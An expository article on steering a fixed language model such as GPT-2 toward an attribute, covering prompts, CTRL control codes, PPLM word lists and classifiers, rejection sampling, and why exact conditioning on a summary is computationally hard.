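# Steering a fixed language model with control codes, word lists and classifiers

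## What it means to condition a language model

Controlled text generation is the task of getting a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text, to produce text with a chosen property, such as a topic, a tone or agreement with a short description. The property is called an *attribute*, written a. Conditioning the model on an attribute means drawing only texts that have it, while keeping their relative probabilities the same. If one cheerful story was twice as likely as another before conditioning, it should still be twice as likely afterwards. One way to do this is to train a new model for every attribute, which is slow and costly. The alternative is to leave a pretrained model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged and steer it from outside while it generates text. A model used this way is called a *fixed model*.

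Much of the research on steering used GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. Far stronger models have since replaced it, but they also mostly produce text from left to right, and the same arithmetic applies.

### From next-token probabilities to whole texts

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed list of 50,257 entries. Radford, Wu and colleagues built the list from bytes so that the model can represent any string (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). The model can take in up to 1,024 tokens at once. It comes in four sizes, from 117 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, and steering experiments often use the 345-million-parameter version, "GPT-2 medium".

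The network takes the text so far, called the prefix, and computes a score, or logit, for every token on the list. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the computer draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, repeating these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end.

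The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the next-token probabilities together:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

If the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then gives "the" 0.5 after it, the pair has probability 0.22. Multiplying in this way makes the probabilities of long texts tiny, so researchers prefer a measure that does not depend on length. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is the n-th root of one over the text's probability. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a lower perplexity means that the model gives the text a higher probability per token. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues measured a perplexity of 29.41 for their smallest model and 18.34 for their largest. Steering research uses perplexity as a rough sign of fluency.

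Sampling from a model's raw probabilities often spoils sentences, because each odd token is unlikely but there are thousands of them, and together they come up often enough to matter. Practitioners keep only the few most likely tokens at each step, or lower the "temperature" by dividing the logits by a number below one before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Such settings change the distribution before any steering starts. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) treat them as a free choice of starting point in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*. That seems right, provided that people compare steered text with unsteered text from the same settings.

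### Why a prompt is the easy condition

A prompt fixes the first tokens of the text. The remaining factors in the chain rule are probabilities of later tokens given earlier ones, which the network already computes, so it can continue from the prompt without any correction to its probabilities or change to its weights. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) lists prefixes as the first easy case and contrasts them with suffixes. A letter that must open with "Dear Sir" is easy to generate. But if it must close with "Yours faithfully" at the two-hundredth token, every earlier choice affects whether the text can still reach that ending naturally, and the next-token probabilities do not take the required ending into account.

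A prompt conditions a language model only on the text starting with the prompt's words, so the continuation may not fit what those words describe. If someone types "The following story is cheerful:" into GPT-2, the model produces what tends to follow those words in its training data, which came from web pages. This is often a cheerful story, but it can also be a sarcastic one or a list of links. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported reasonable samples about half the time for prompts on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit, and less often for technical or esoteric ones. Later models do much better because their developers trained them further on instructions paired with good responses.

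### Conditions that need more than a prompt

A control code is a label for a kind of text. Developers place it before each text of that kind in training, so that the model generates similar text when later given the label. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model this way. When the model is used, the code is just another prefix. It works because the training data linked it to a kind of text, and a label that never appeared in training has no such link.

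A bag of words is an unordered list, such as "planet, orbit, telescope", that represents a topic and sets a condition on the text still to come. A text scores well when words from the list are likely in it. Someone has to write the list, but no training is needed. A discriminator covers attributes that no word list captures well, such as positive tone. It is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to give the probability that a text has the attribute. Word lists and discriminators are both *attribute models*, a term for anything that scores how well a text fits an attribute.

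A summary is the most demanding of these conditions, because it can specify who does what to whom across a whole article. OpenAI showed that GPT-2 can attempt to summarize an article from a prompt alone, since the article comes first and the summary after it. Steering requires the reverse, writing an article that fits a given summary. A fixed model can roughly score that fit without any further training. If the summary is placed after a finished article, the product of the probabilities of the summary's tokens estimates how well the two match. But this score is available only once the article is complete, which is too late to guide the writing. If the summary is placed first, it becomes an ordinary prompt and has the same weakness as the "cheerful" example, because the model just continues a document that happens to open with a summary.

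Another option is a *class-conditional model*, such as CTRL, which is trained to produce text given the label directly, without an attribute model. The usual way to get one with less compute is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a pretrained model on new data, so that some or all of its weights change. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, and the model could then produce reviews for a given star rating and product category. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, object that fine-tuning rarely changes the attribute alone, since the model also learns whatever else distinguishes the new data from the old. A model fine-tuned on positive product reviews may learn to talk about products as well as to be positive.

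The amounts of training differ enormously. Most of the parameter counts here come from a comparison in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019). The paper's method, PPLM, steers GPT-2 medium by making small changes to its internal activations.

| Condition | What someone must train | Parameters trained |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | 0 |
| Control code (CTRL) | The whole language model, once, with its codes | 1.63 billion |
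| Label, through fine-tuning of GPT-2 medium | The language model again, usually for each attribute | 345 million |
| Bag of words (PPLM) | Nothing; a person writes the list | 0 |
| Discriminator (PPLM) | A one-layer classifier for each attribute | About 1,000 |
| Summary | Nothing if the fixed model scores the match; otherwise a separate scorer | 0, or the size of the scorer |

Only plug-in methods such as PPLM, which add an attribute model to an existing language model, strictly offer control "without retraining", though people describe several of these approaches that way. PPLM's discriminator still needs training, but a classifier with a thousand parameters takes little. CTRL needs no further training in use because Keskar and colleagues did all the training in advance, when they also had to fix the set of codes. A user who wants an attribute outside those codes has to use prompting or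 train the model further.

### The exact rule for the next token

For attributes of the finished text there is an exact recipe, and it takes two lines to derive. Start with the definition of conditional probability, with everything given the prefix:

P(next | prefix, a) = P(next and a | prefix) ÷ P(a | prefix)

Then split the numerator with the chain rule, into the probability of the token and the probability of the attribute given that token:

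P(next | prefix, a) = P(next | prefix) × P(a | prefix + next) ÷ P(a | prefix)

The first factor on the right is the token's ordinary probability under the fixed model. The other two are *continuation probabilities*, meaning the chance, under the fixed model, that a partly written text will have the attribute once it is finished. The rule multiplies each token's ordinary probability by the continuation probability after that token and divides by the continuation probability before it. This raises the probability of tokens that make the attribute more likely and lowers the probability of those that make it less likely.

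A continuation probability is a sum over every possible ending. Each term is the ending's probability under the model multiplied by how well the finished text has the attribute. The sum usually has far too many terms to compute. The continuation probability also equals the average of the continuation probabilities one token later, weighted by the next-token probabilities, which is why the adjusted probabilities sum to one.

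Applying the rule at every step gives exact conditioning on the whole text. When the steps multiply together, each continuation probability appears once on top and once underneath, and all of them cancel except the last and the first:

P(text | a) = P(text) × P(a | text) ÷ P(a)

Conditioning on a yes-or-no attribute a multiplies the probability of every text that has the attribute by the same number, 1 ÷ P(a), and sets the probability of every other text to zero. The texts that have the attribute therefore keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

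The rule appears in several forms. Yang and Klein leave out the denominator, which is the same for every candidate token, and rescale at the end. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio unchanged. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) allows any score on the full text to replace the probability of a, so a human-preference model or a checker of mathematical answers can define the target. In all of these forms, when a classifier supplies P(a | text), "exact" means exact with respect to that classifier. If the classifier mistakes sarcasm for praise, exact conditioning on praise will produce sarcasm in the proportions its scores imply.

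A small example shows the rule at work. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.9, or B, with probability 0.1. The finished text has the attribute with probability 0.05 after A and 0.8 after B. Before the first token, the continuation probability is the weighted average:

P(a) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.045 + 0.08 = 0.125

The rule then gives

P(A | a) = 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.125 = 0.36

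P(B | a) = 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.125 = 0.64

B was unlikely before conditioning and is now the more likely first token, but A still begins more than a third of the texts with the attribute because it was so common originally. Always choosing B would exclude all of those texts. Another shortcut, greedy constrained decoding, blocks only the tokens that make the attribute impossible. It can enforce the grammar of a programming language, for instance. Here it would change nothing at the first step, since both tokens can still lead to a text with the attribute. A would keep its probability of 0.9, two and a half times the correct value.

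KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over draws from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Changing the first token's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.36 and 0.64 gives a KL divergence of about 1.24 bits (using logarithms to base 2). If the attribute is yes-or-no, the divergence for the whole text is exactly 3 bits, because the attribute has a probability of one in eight and 8 is 2 to the power of 3. The remaining 1.76 bits come from later tokens, so more than half of the steering remains even if the first token is drawn from exactly the right distribution. Dathathri and colleagues use KL divergence to keep the steered model's output close to the unsteered model's. Zhao and colleagues use it to measure how far a sampling method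 is from the exact conditional distribution.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling conditions a language model exactly without computing any continuation probabilities. It samples complete texts from the fixed model, checks each one, and keeps those that have the attribute. Out of 1,000 drafts in the example, about 900 open with A, and 45 of those have the attribute. About 100 open with B, and 80 of those have it. That leaves 125 texts, 64% of which open with B, the share given by the rule. If the classifier gives graded scores, the method keeps each draft with a probability equal to its score.

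The drawback of this method is that it discards complete texts. It takes 1 ÷ P(a) drafts on average to get one success, which is 8 here, and after 8 drafts there is still about a 34% chance that none has succeeded. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that, in general, accepted samples follow the right distribution but nothing guarantees how many drafts must be rejected first. Generating eight drafts is practical for a paragraph. An attribute that one free draft in a million has would need a million drafts on average, and a detailed summary could easily be rarer than that.

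Parys and colleagues put the acceptance rate below 1% in many structured domains, which means more than a hundred drafts per usable text. They record every opening that can no longer lead to a valid text and subtract its probability from later draws, which reduces the number of rejected drafts while keeping the samples exact. In their tests on generating inputs for software testing, the rejection rate fell to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, while in some cases a simpler method that remembered only the failures it had seen still rejected more than 99% after 1,000. The method works because some errors, such as a misplaced bracket in a program, make a text invalid whatever follows. Openings can seldom be ruled out this way for topic or tone, as Yang and Klein point out for topic and formality. A gloomy first paragraph, for example, can still lead to a cheerful story.

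## Why exact conditioning on a summary is out of reach

Suppose someone wants GPT-2 to write a news article that fits the summary "A town council votes to close its only library after a budget shortfall," which is about fifteen tokens long. Rejection sampling would need far too many drafts to produce such articles in the right proportions, and there are good reasons to think no general method can do this quickly.

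### Scoring a finished article

Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to summarize by placing "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after an article and letting the model continue for 100 tokens. At each step they sampled from only the two most likely tokens, which reduced repetition. The same layout can be used to score a summary that a person supplies, but the calculation must use the model's raw probabilities, because almost any summary written by a person would score zero if only two tokens were allowed at each step.

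Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an article given the summary, up to a constant:

P(article | summary) ∝ P(article) × P(summary | article)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The missing constant is 1 ÷ P(summary), where P(summary) is the average score over everything GPT-2 might write. Nobody can compute that average, but comparing two finished articles does not require it. If article A is twice as probable as article B under GPT-2, and the summary is a hundred times as probable given B as given A, then B is fifty times as probable as A given the summary.

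With the formula, we can compute the relative probability of any given text under the exact conditional distribution, and so rank existing articles, but it does not show how to choose the first token of a new one. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, stress this gap between having a distribution and having a sampler for it.

### What rejection would cost

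The most literal version of rejection sampling lets GPT-2 write an article, add "TL;DR:" and write its own summary. It keeps the article only if that summary matches the requested one word for word. Even a perfectly fitting article allows many different summaries. Suppose that such an article gives each token of the requested summary a probability of 0.2, which is generous. The probability of an exact match is then

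0.2¹⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 3 in 100 billion, so it takes some 30 billion fitting articles to get one match. Most drafts will not fit at all. If one free draft in a million is about a council closing its library, and the others contribute next to nothing, the total comes to about 3 × 10¹⁶ drafts.

Most of those drafts are needed only because the summary has to match word for word. A person who asks for an article with a given summary seldom cares whether GPT-2 would have phrased the summary that way, and wants only an article that a human or automatic judge would accept as fitting it. The judge would accept a fitting article with probability near one, so the number of drafts needed falls to about a million per success. That is still a lot for one article, and each further detail in the summary, such as the vote count or the mayor's name, multiplies the number.

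The two conditions also favour different articles. If an article quotes the summary sentence in full, GPT-2 can copy it after "TL;DR:", perhaps with a probability of 0.9 per token. That gives a score of about 0.2, roughly six billion times the score of an article that merely fits, though a judge would accept both. Articles that quote the summary are rare, but their high scores also rule out an obvious way to speed up rejection sampling. The method stays exact if every score is first divided by the highest score that any article can reach. If no article scored above 3 in 100 billion, this would remove the factor of 30 billion. Because some articles quote the summary, the highest score is close to one, and dividing by it makes almost no difference.

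### Why each token needs a sum over endings

To avoid discarding whole drafts, one would have to steer token by token with the exact rule, which needs a continuation probability for each candidate token. Here, that probability is the average score of all the articles that could still follow. With 500 tokens left to write and 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10²³⁵⁰ possible endings.

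Much simpler conditions run into the same problem. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) expresses the probability of a future event, such as a given token next appearing at a certain position, as a sum over all the sequences in which that event happens. If "library" is to appear next exactly three tokens from now, about 2.5 billion pairs of other tokens could come before it, and computing the exact probability requires running the network on each pair. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) gives the example of a whole text that must end in the word "dog". The sum then covers every text with that ending.

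Scoring the unfinished article instead does not help much. GPT-2 can score the summary after two paragraphs followed by "TL;DR:", but this treats the article as if it ended there. An opening about a routine council meeting would score badly, although it is a natural way to start the library story. Even a ban on a single word affects the text long before the word would appear. Kim and colleagues give the example of removing all texts that contain "malaria". Exact conditioning lowers the probability of openings about mosquitoes and disease, because many of their continuations contain the word. Greedy constrained decoding only blocks the word itself, so those openings stay as likely as before.

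Since the continuation probability is an average, one could estimate it by finishing the draft many times at random and averaging the scores. This works if a fair share of the endings succeed. If only one in a million does, a thousand trial endings for each candidate token will nearly always score zero, leaving no basis for choosing between tokens. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, make the same objection to sampling for rare attributes. Sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many drafts at once and copies the promising ones, uses computation more efficiently but still needs an early sign of which drafts are promising.

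### Putting the summary first

Putting the summary first, as an ordinary prompt, avoids these sums but changes the condition. GPT-2 then generates the kind of text that tends to follow such an opening in its training data, whether or not that text would lead it to write the summary afterwards. The library sentence might be followed by the rest of the article, the next headline on a news page, or a reader's comment about the council.

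The two conditions come close where the training data contains many documents that open with an accurate summary. Scientific papers usually open with an abstract, and stories may open with a synopsis. A prompt can exploit this by imitating their layout, for example with a title, the word "Abstract" and a heading for the introduction. Even then, the conditions differ, because the model writes in the manner of documents that have abstracts, whereas the summary-last condition covers every kind of article that GPT-2 might write. The two would agree exactly only if the relative probabilities of summary and article pairs were the same in either order, which GPT-2's training does not ensure.

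### Training GPT-2 to expect a summary

Fine-tuning can train a model to write the passage that a preceding summary describes. Duval, Lamson and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Writer's Block*, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 this way on 313 older novels from Project Gutenberg. They cut the novels into paragraphs of 400 to 1,700 characters and summarized each one with four different programs. In training, the model received one of the four summaries, chosen at random, together with the paragraphs before and after, the genre, the desired length and a list of names. It then predicted the missing paragraph, and only its errors on that paragraph changed the weights. The project, including preliminary experiments, cost about 150 dollars.

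On novels it had not seen, the fine-tuned model used the requested names much more often than plain GPT-2 did. Its paragraphs were also closer to the real ones, though slightly less fluent than plain GPT-2's. The reported tests of content control used ten keywords in place of a written summary, and use of the requested keywords increased less than use of the requested names. The evidence for control by summary is therefore weaker than the evidence for control by name. Duval and colleagues also gave plain GPT-2 the same context and found that the model could not use it. That comparison may be a little unfair to prompting, because the context used special labels in a way that plain GPT-2 had not encountered in training.

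Fine-tuning also changes the target. The model learns an approximation to the same formula with different ingredients:

P(paragraph | summary) ∝ P(paragraph in the novels) × P(summary from the programs | paragraph)

The novels have replaced GPT-2's own distribution over texts, and the summarizing programs have replaced the "TL;DR:" score. To stay closer to the original question, someone could have GPT-2 write many articles and summarize each one, then train a new model on the pairs with the summary first. (Instruction-trained models, which also learn from requests paired with texts that meet them, can write to a summary without this extra training.) A model that learned these reversed pairs perfectly would sample from exactly the right distribution without computing sums or rejecting drafts. The training data is easy to make because summarizing an article is easier than writing one to match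 a summary. But computational limits almost certainly prevent a fast left-to-right model from always learning such pairs perfectly.

### Counting problems inside a language model

The argument relies on two ideas from complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

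#P is the corresponding class of counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would make all of this counting fast. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since a count above zero already shows that a solution exists.

The standard example is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, such as

(v₁ or v₂) and (v₁ or v₃)

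If v₁ is true, the other two variables can take any values, which gives four solutions. If v₁ is false, both others must be true, which gives one more. So five of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula. With 300 variables there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments to check, and no known shortcut works for every formula.

Pachet and Roy turn any such formula with m variables into a small language model. It has five tokens: 0, 1, two filler tokens and an end marker. It generates text as follows:

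1. It writes m tokens, each of them 0 or 1 with equal probability. These stand for the values false and true of the m variables.
2. If the values satisfy the formula, it writes the end marker at position m + 1.
3. If they do not, it writes one of the two filler tokens with equal probability, and then the end marker.

Each next-token probability is quick to compute, because it is quick to check whether given values satisfy a formula. If we condition the model on ending at exactly position m + 1, only the satisfying assignments qualify. Each has probability 1 ÷ 2ᵐ, so the probability of the condition is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, which is 5/8 for the formula above. A general method for computing this probability would let us count the solutions of any formula, so the problem is #P-hard.

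Computing the exact probability of the next token requires the same counts. Before conditioning, the first token is 1 with probability 0.5. Four of the five solutions start with 1, so after conditioning the probability is 0.8, and no general method can find this number without counting.

In the same model, a satisfying text has probability 1 ÷ 2ᵐ. Each failed assignment splits its probability between two texts, one for each filler token, so each of those texts is half as probable. If the formula has a solution, the most probable text is therefore a satisfying one. This makes finding a model's most probable text NP-hard in general, even with no condition on the output.

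Pachet and Roy then apply the counting result to filling a gap between a fixed opening and a fixed ending. If the opening is empty and the ending is just an end marker at a set position, filling the gap is the same as the counting problem. So any general method that fills gaps exactly by adjusting next-token probabilities from left to right must compute #P-hard quantities. The summary task is also a gap-filling problem, with an empty opening, a gap as long as an article, and a fixed ending made up of "TL;DR:" and the summary. According to Pachet and Roy, practical systems for filling gaps in text and music avoid the problem by training a separate model or by sampling approximately.

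An older result is closer to the case of an ordinary summary. The example formula contains no "not", and setting every variable to true always satisfies a formula of this kind. Yet Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting the solutions of such formulas is intractable. He also proved that even approximating the count is intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula he studied. Finding one solution can therefore be trivial even when giving every solution its correct share is hard. Similarly, one article about a library closing is easy to write, but exact conditioning has to give every possible article on the subject its correct probability.

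Approximate counting is easier than exact counting only in a limited sense. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) argue in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that counting becomes provably easier under just one kind of relaxation, which is accepting an answer that is probably within a set factor of the true count. Even that result assumes access to an "oracle" that instantly solves any problem in NP.

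### Why more training does not remove the limit

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, show that even a large model cannot, in general, learn these hard-to-compute probabilities in advance. They consider texts that consist of a formula followed by one of its solutions. Scoring such a text is easy, since a program only has to check the solution. But to write the first token after the formula, a left-to-right model has to determine whether any solution begins with that token. They prove that doing this for every formula is NP-hard.

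Their result covers every compact autoregressive model, meaning any left-to-right model whose running time and number of parameters grow only polynomially with the length of the text. It holds no matter how much data and computation go into training, even if training finds the best possible parameters. For some distributions, such a model cannot get the next-token probabilities right even to within a constant factor. A model of exponential size could store all the answers in a table, but it would soon become too large to build as the text got longer. The proof assumes that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly even with a compact set of precomputed parameters, which is a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

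Kim and colleagues adapt the proof to a setting closer to steering. Their fixed model writes a formula and then a candidate solution, which may be wrong. A fast checker accepts only the correct pairs. Conditioning the model on acceptance gives a distribution in which a formula appears only if it has a solution. If a fast left-to-right model had that distribution, one could test whether any formula has a solution by checking whether the model gave it a probability above zero. So, assuming P ≠ NP, conditioning a fast model on a fast yes-or-no check can give a distribution that no fast left-to-right model can match exactly, however that model was obtained.

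Some conditions are easy to check but infeasible to meet, such as requiring a text to open with the two prime factors of a given 600-digit number. Anyone can check a candidate by multiplying, but no known method can find the factors of such numbers in practice on ordinary computers. Rejection sampling would almost never succeed, so fine-tuning on successful drafts would have no examples to use. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use sentences that state a number and then its prime factors. An ordinary program can produce these easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them before it prints the sentence. An efficient left-to-right model has to write the number before its factors, and it fails once the numbers are large enough, provided that factoring is as hard as people think.

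*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) extends this to every one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. A text that gives the result before the input is hard to write from left to right, but easy if the model can write the input first and then insert the result in front of it. A model with enough private memory could also choose the primes privately, then write the number and its factors in order. The paper shows that k bits of private memory can be replaced by making the model roughly 2ᵏ times larger, so a few bits add little. None of this helps when the user supplies the number in advance, as the user does with a summary.

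Factoring shows how reversing the order can turn an easy task into a hard one. Finding an article that fits a summary is much easier than factoring a product of primes, though. People write articles from summaries all the time, and countless articles fit the same summary, while the product has only one factorization. For a typical summary, the hard part is producing the fitting articles in the right proportions, as in Roth's formulas.

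### How much of this applies to GPT-2

Under their stated assumptions, these worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that works for every model and condition in the class they cover. A fast method that worked for GPT-2 and news summaries but failed on models built from logical formulas would not contradict them. The #P-hardness of computing probabilities like P(summary) also does not by itself make sampling hard, because rejection sampling draws exact samples without computing P(summary). Exact token-by-token steering, however, does require that kind of probability.

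Moreover, statements about polynomial growth make sense only for problems that can get larger without limit, and GPT-2 is a single network that can take in at most 1,024 tokens. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, point out that any such model is a finite Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. Its states are all the texts that fit in the model's window. For a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, there are 14 states, and Zekri and colleagues wrote out the full table of transition probabilities. In principle, one could use the same table for GPT-2 to compute every continuation probability exactly, but it would have about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ states, far too many for the table to be of practical use.

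Nobody has proved that conditioning GPT-2 on the library summary is hard, but it seems out of reach in practice because the direct sum has far too many terms to compute, no one has found structure in GPT-2 that would shorten it, and a shortcut that works for all models almost certainly does not exist. Approximation may be easier. News articles are much more predictable than logical formulas, and the first sentence often reveals the subject, so a classifier that needs little compute may be able to guess a good part of the continuation probability early on. Most steering methods depend on this being possible.

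### Why a Markov model escapes

In a simple Markov model of text, each word depends only on the one before it, so exact conditioning on a distant word is easy. For example, a model might generate strings of "sun" and "rain". "Sun" is followed by "sun" with probability 0.9 and by "rain" with probability 0.1, while "rain" is followed by either word with probability 0.5. The text starts with "sun", and we require the fourth word to be "rain".

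The calculation works backwards from the end. With one word left to write, the chance of success is 0.1 after "sun" and 0.5 after "rain". With two words left, it is

after "sun": 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

after "rain": 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

With three words left, the chance after the opening "sun" is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.156. The exact rule then picks "rain" as the second word with probability 0.1 × 0.30 ÷ 0.156, or about 0.19, nearly double the usual 0.1. Each further word doubles the number of possible strings but adds only two numbers to the calculation, because the probabilities of later words depend only on the last word so far. A model of this kind with GPT-2's vocabulary would need 50,257 numbers for each position, which a computer can manage.

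The method also covers conditions that a program can track with a small, fixed memory. To require the word "library" somewhere in the text, the program only has to store whether the word has appeared yet. As Pachet and Roy explain, it can then work backwards over every combination of last word and stored value. GPT-2 does not allow this, because its next-token probabilities can depend on everything in its window. Two drafts that end in the same word may have quite different likely continuations, so each would need its own entry.

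Conditioning on a summary would be hard even for a Markov model, because checking the condition requires keeping track of more than a small amount of information about the text so far. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues treat the structure of the model and the structure of the condition as separate obstacles. When a neural network scores the text, they know of no efficient way to update its score for a longer text from its score for a shorter one. Their method therefore approximates both the model and the condition. It takes a sample draft, builds a simplified model of similar texts in which each token is independent of the others, and replaces the neural network with a linear approximation around that draft. The average score over possible endings is then quick to compute. In tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, they report that the steered texts had the desired attribute more than 95% of the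 time.

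## Training a model to obey control codes

Training a model to follow control codes avoids the sum over possible endings, because unfinished text no longer has to be scored during generation. CTRL, which Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce released in September 2019, is the best-known early example. Its codes stand for portions of the training data, which explains both their strengths and their weaknesses.

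### How CTRL learns its codes

Most training text comes with a record of its source. Keskar and colleagues used these records as codes, so nobody had to label texts by hand. "Wikipedia", "Books" (from Project Gutenberg) and "Reviews" (from Amazon) each name a large source. Posts from 45 subreddits (topic forums on Reddit) have codes such as "Horror" and "Legal". Finer codes can follow: a star rating after "Reviews", the words "Title:" or "Text:" after a subreddit code, and a page's URL after "Links", the code for general web pages.

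The training procedure has four steps:

1. Treat the text as one long stream of tokens, and insert the finer codes where they belong, often at the start of a document.
2. Cut the stream into sequences of 256 tokens (or 512, in a second version of the model), each from a single source.
3. Put the source's code in front of every sequence.
4. Train the network to predict each token from the code and the tokens before it.

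The last step is normal language-model training, except that every factor in the chain rule now includes the code:

P(text | code) = P(x₁ | code) × P(x₂ | code, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | code, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Step 3 repeats the source's control code on every sequence, so a passage from the middle of a novel still starts with "Books". The finer codes are not repeated, so the later parts of a long web page can appear without their URL.

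The training data came to 140 GB of text. CTRL's vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens, roughly five times as many as GPT-2's. It includes most common words whole, so a long text takes fewer tokens. Training ran for 800,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each and took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips.

### What the codes do

The simplest demonstration keeps the prompt fixed and changes the code. With the prompt "A knife", the code "Horror" produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while "Reviews" produced a satisfied customer's comments on a kitchen knife. With "My neighbor is", "Relationships" produced a complaint about a jerk next door, and "Legal" produced text about a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool.

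Codes can also be combined. Without any prompt, "Reviews" followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product. A rating of 1.0 produced complaints about a flimsy phone case. The rating changed the tone, but both texts were still product reviews.

URLs give the finest control, because a user can invent one. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address containing a date and the words "us president meets british pm". With 2007 in the address, CTRL wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair. With 2014 it wrote about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and with 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. An address with the words "star" and "spotted" produced a text about astronomy when the site was CNN, and a sighting of the actor Winona Ryder when it was an entertainment site. The address controls which associations CTRL draws on, but the text can still be false. The 2007 address was dated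 September, after Blair had left office, and the 2018 story described a first meeting between Trump and May, who had met the year before.

Some combinations of code and prompt work even though they probably never occurred in training. When the "Diet" code preceded an English sentence about losing weight and its German translation, CTRL continued with alternating English and German lines on the same subject. These lines formed a coherent sequence. Lines generated with the "Translation" code did not, because its training data consisted of shuffled single sentences. "Politics" with a French title produced a French post about American immigration policy, although Keskar and colleagues found no French examples of this kind in the data. The evidence for all of this is printed samples, which show that the codes can work in these ways but not how often they do.

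### A penalty that can reward repetition

The CTRL paper also introduced a sampling method that people now use with many other models. When asked for the capital of Australia, CTRL gives "Canberra" the highest probability, but random sampling will sometimes pick Melbourne or Sydney. Always taking the most likely token avoids this but tends to produce loops of repeated phrases. To avoid both problems, Keskar and colleagues sampled nearly greedily and divided the score of every token already generated by about 1.2 before the softmax.

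Suppose that "library" has already appeared and has a score of 6, while "council" is new and has a score of 5. If these are the only candidates, the softmax gives "library" a probability of 0.73. The penalty divides the score for "library" by 1.2, which lowers it to 5 and makes the two words equally likely. If the score were negative, dividing it by 1.2 would raise it instead.

Subtracting 12 from both scores makes them −6 and −7. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so "library" still has a probability of 0.73. But the penalty now raises the score of "library", the repeated word, to −6 ÷ 1.2 = −5, and its probability to 0.88.

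The published formula makes no exception for negative scores. Multiplying them by 1.2 instead of dividing them would lower them as intended, and "library" would fall to −7.2, with a probability of 0.45. But the size of the penalty would still depend on where zero lies. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score of each used token always lowers the score, and by the same amount wherever zero lies. In the example, subtracting 1 gives a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

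### Finding the code that best explains a text

A model that gives the probability of a text under each code can also work backwards. Bayes' rule gives

P(code | text) ∝ P(text | code) × P(code)

To find a text's likely sources, one runs it through CTRL once for each source code, multiplies the token probabilities in each run and ranks the codes by the results. Keskar and colleagues call this source attribution. The top three sources for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." were the subreddits for legal advice, personal finance and frugal living. The top source for the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet was Project Gutenberg.

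Small differences in token probability multiply over a sentence. If each token of a twenty-token sentence is 1.25 times as probable under "Legal" as under "Saving", the whole sentence is about 87 times as probable. The ranking also depends on P(code). When Keskar and colleagues set it by the amount of text from each source, the large sources dominated, so they gave every source the same value. The ranking then shows which code makes the text most probable, which may not be the source it most likely came from. If "Saving" covered a hundred times as much text as "Legal", most sentences like the one in the example would come from "Saving", even though each is more probable under "Legal".

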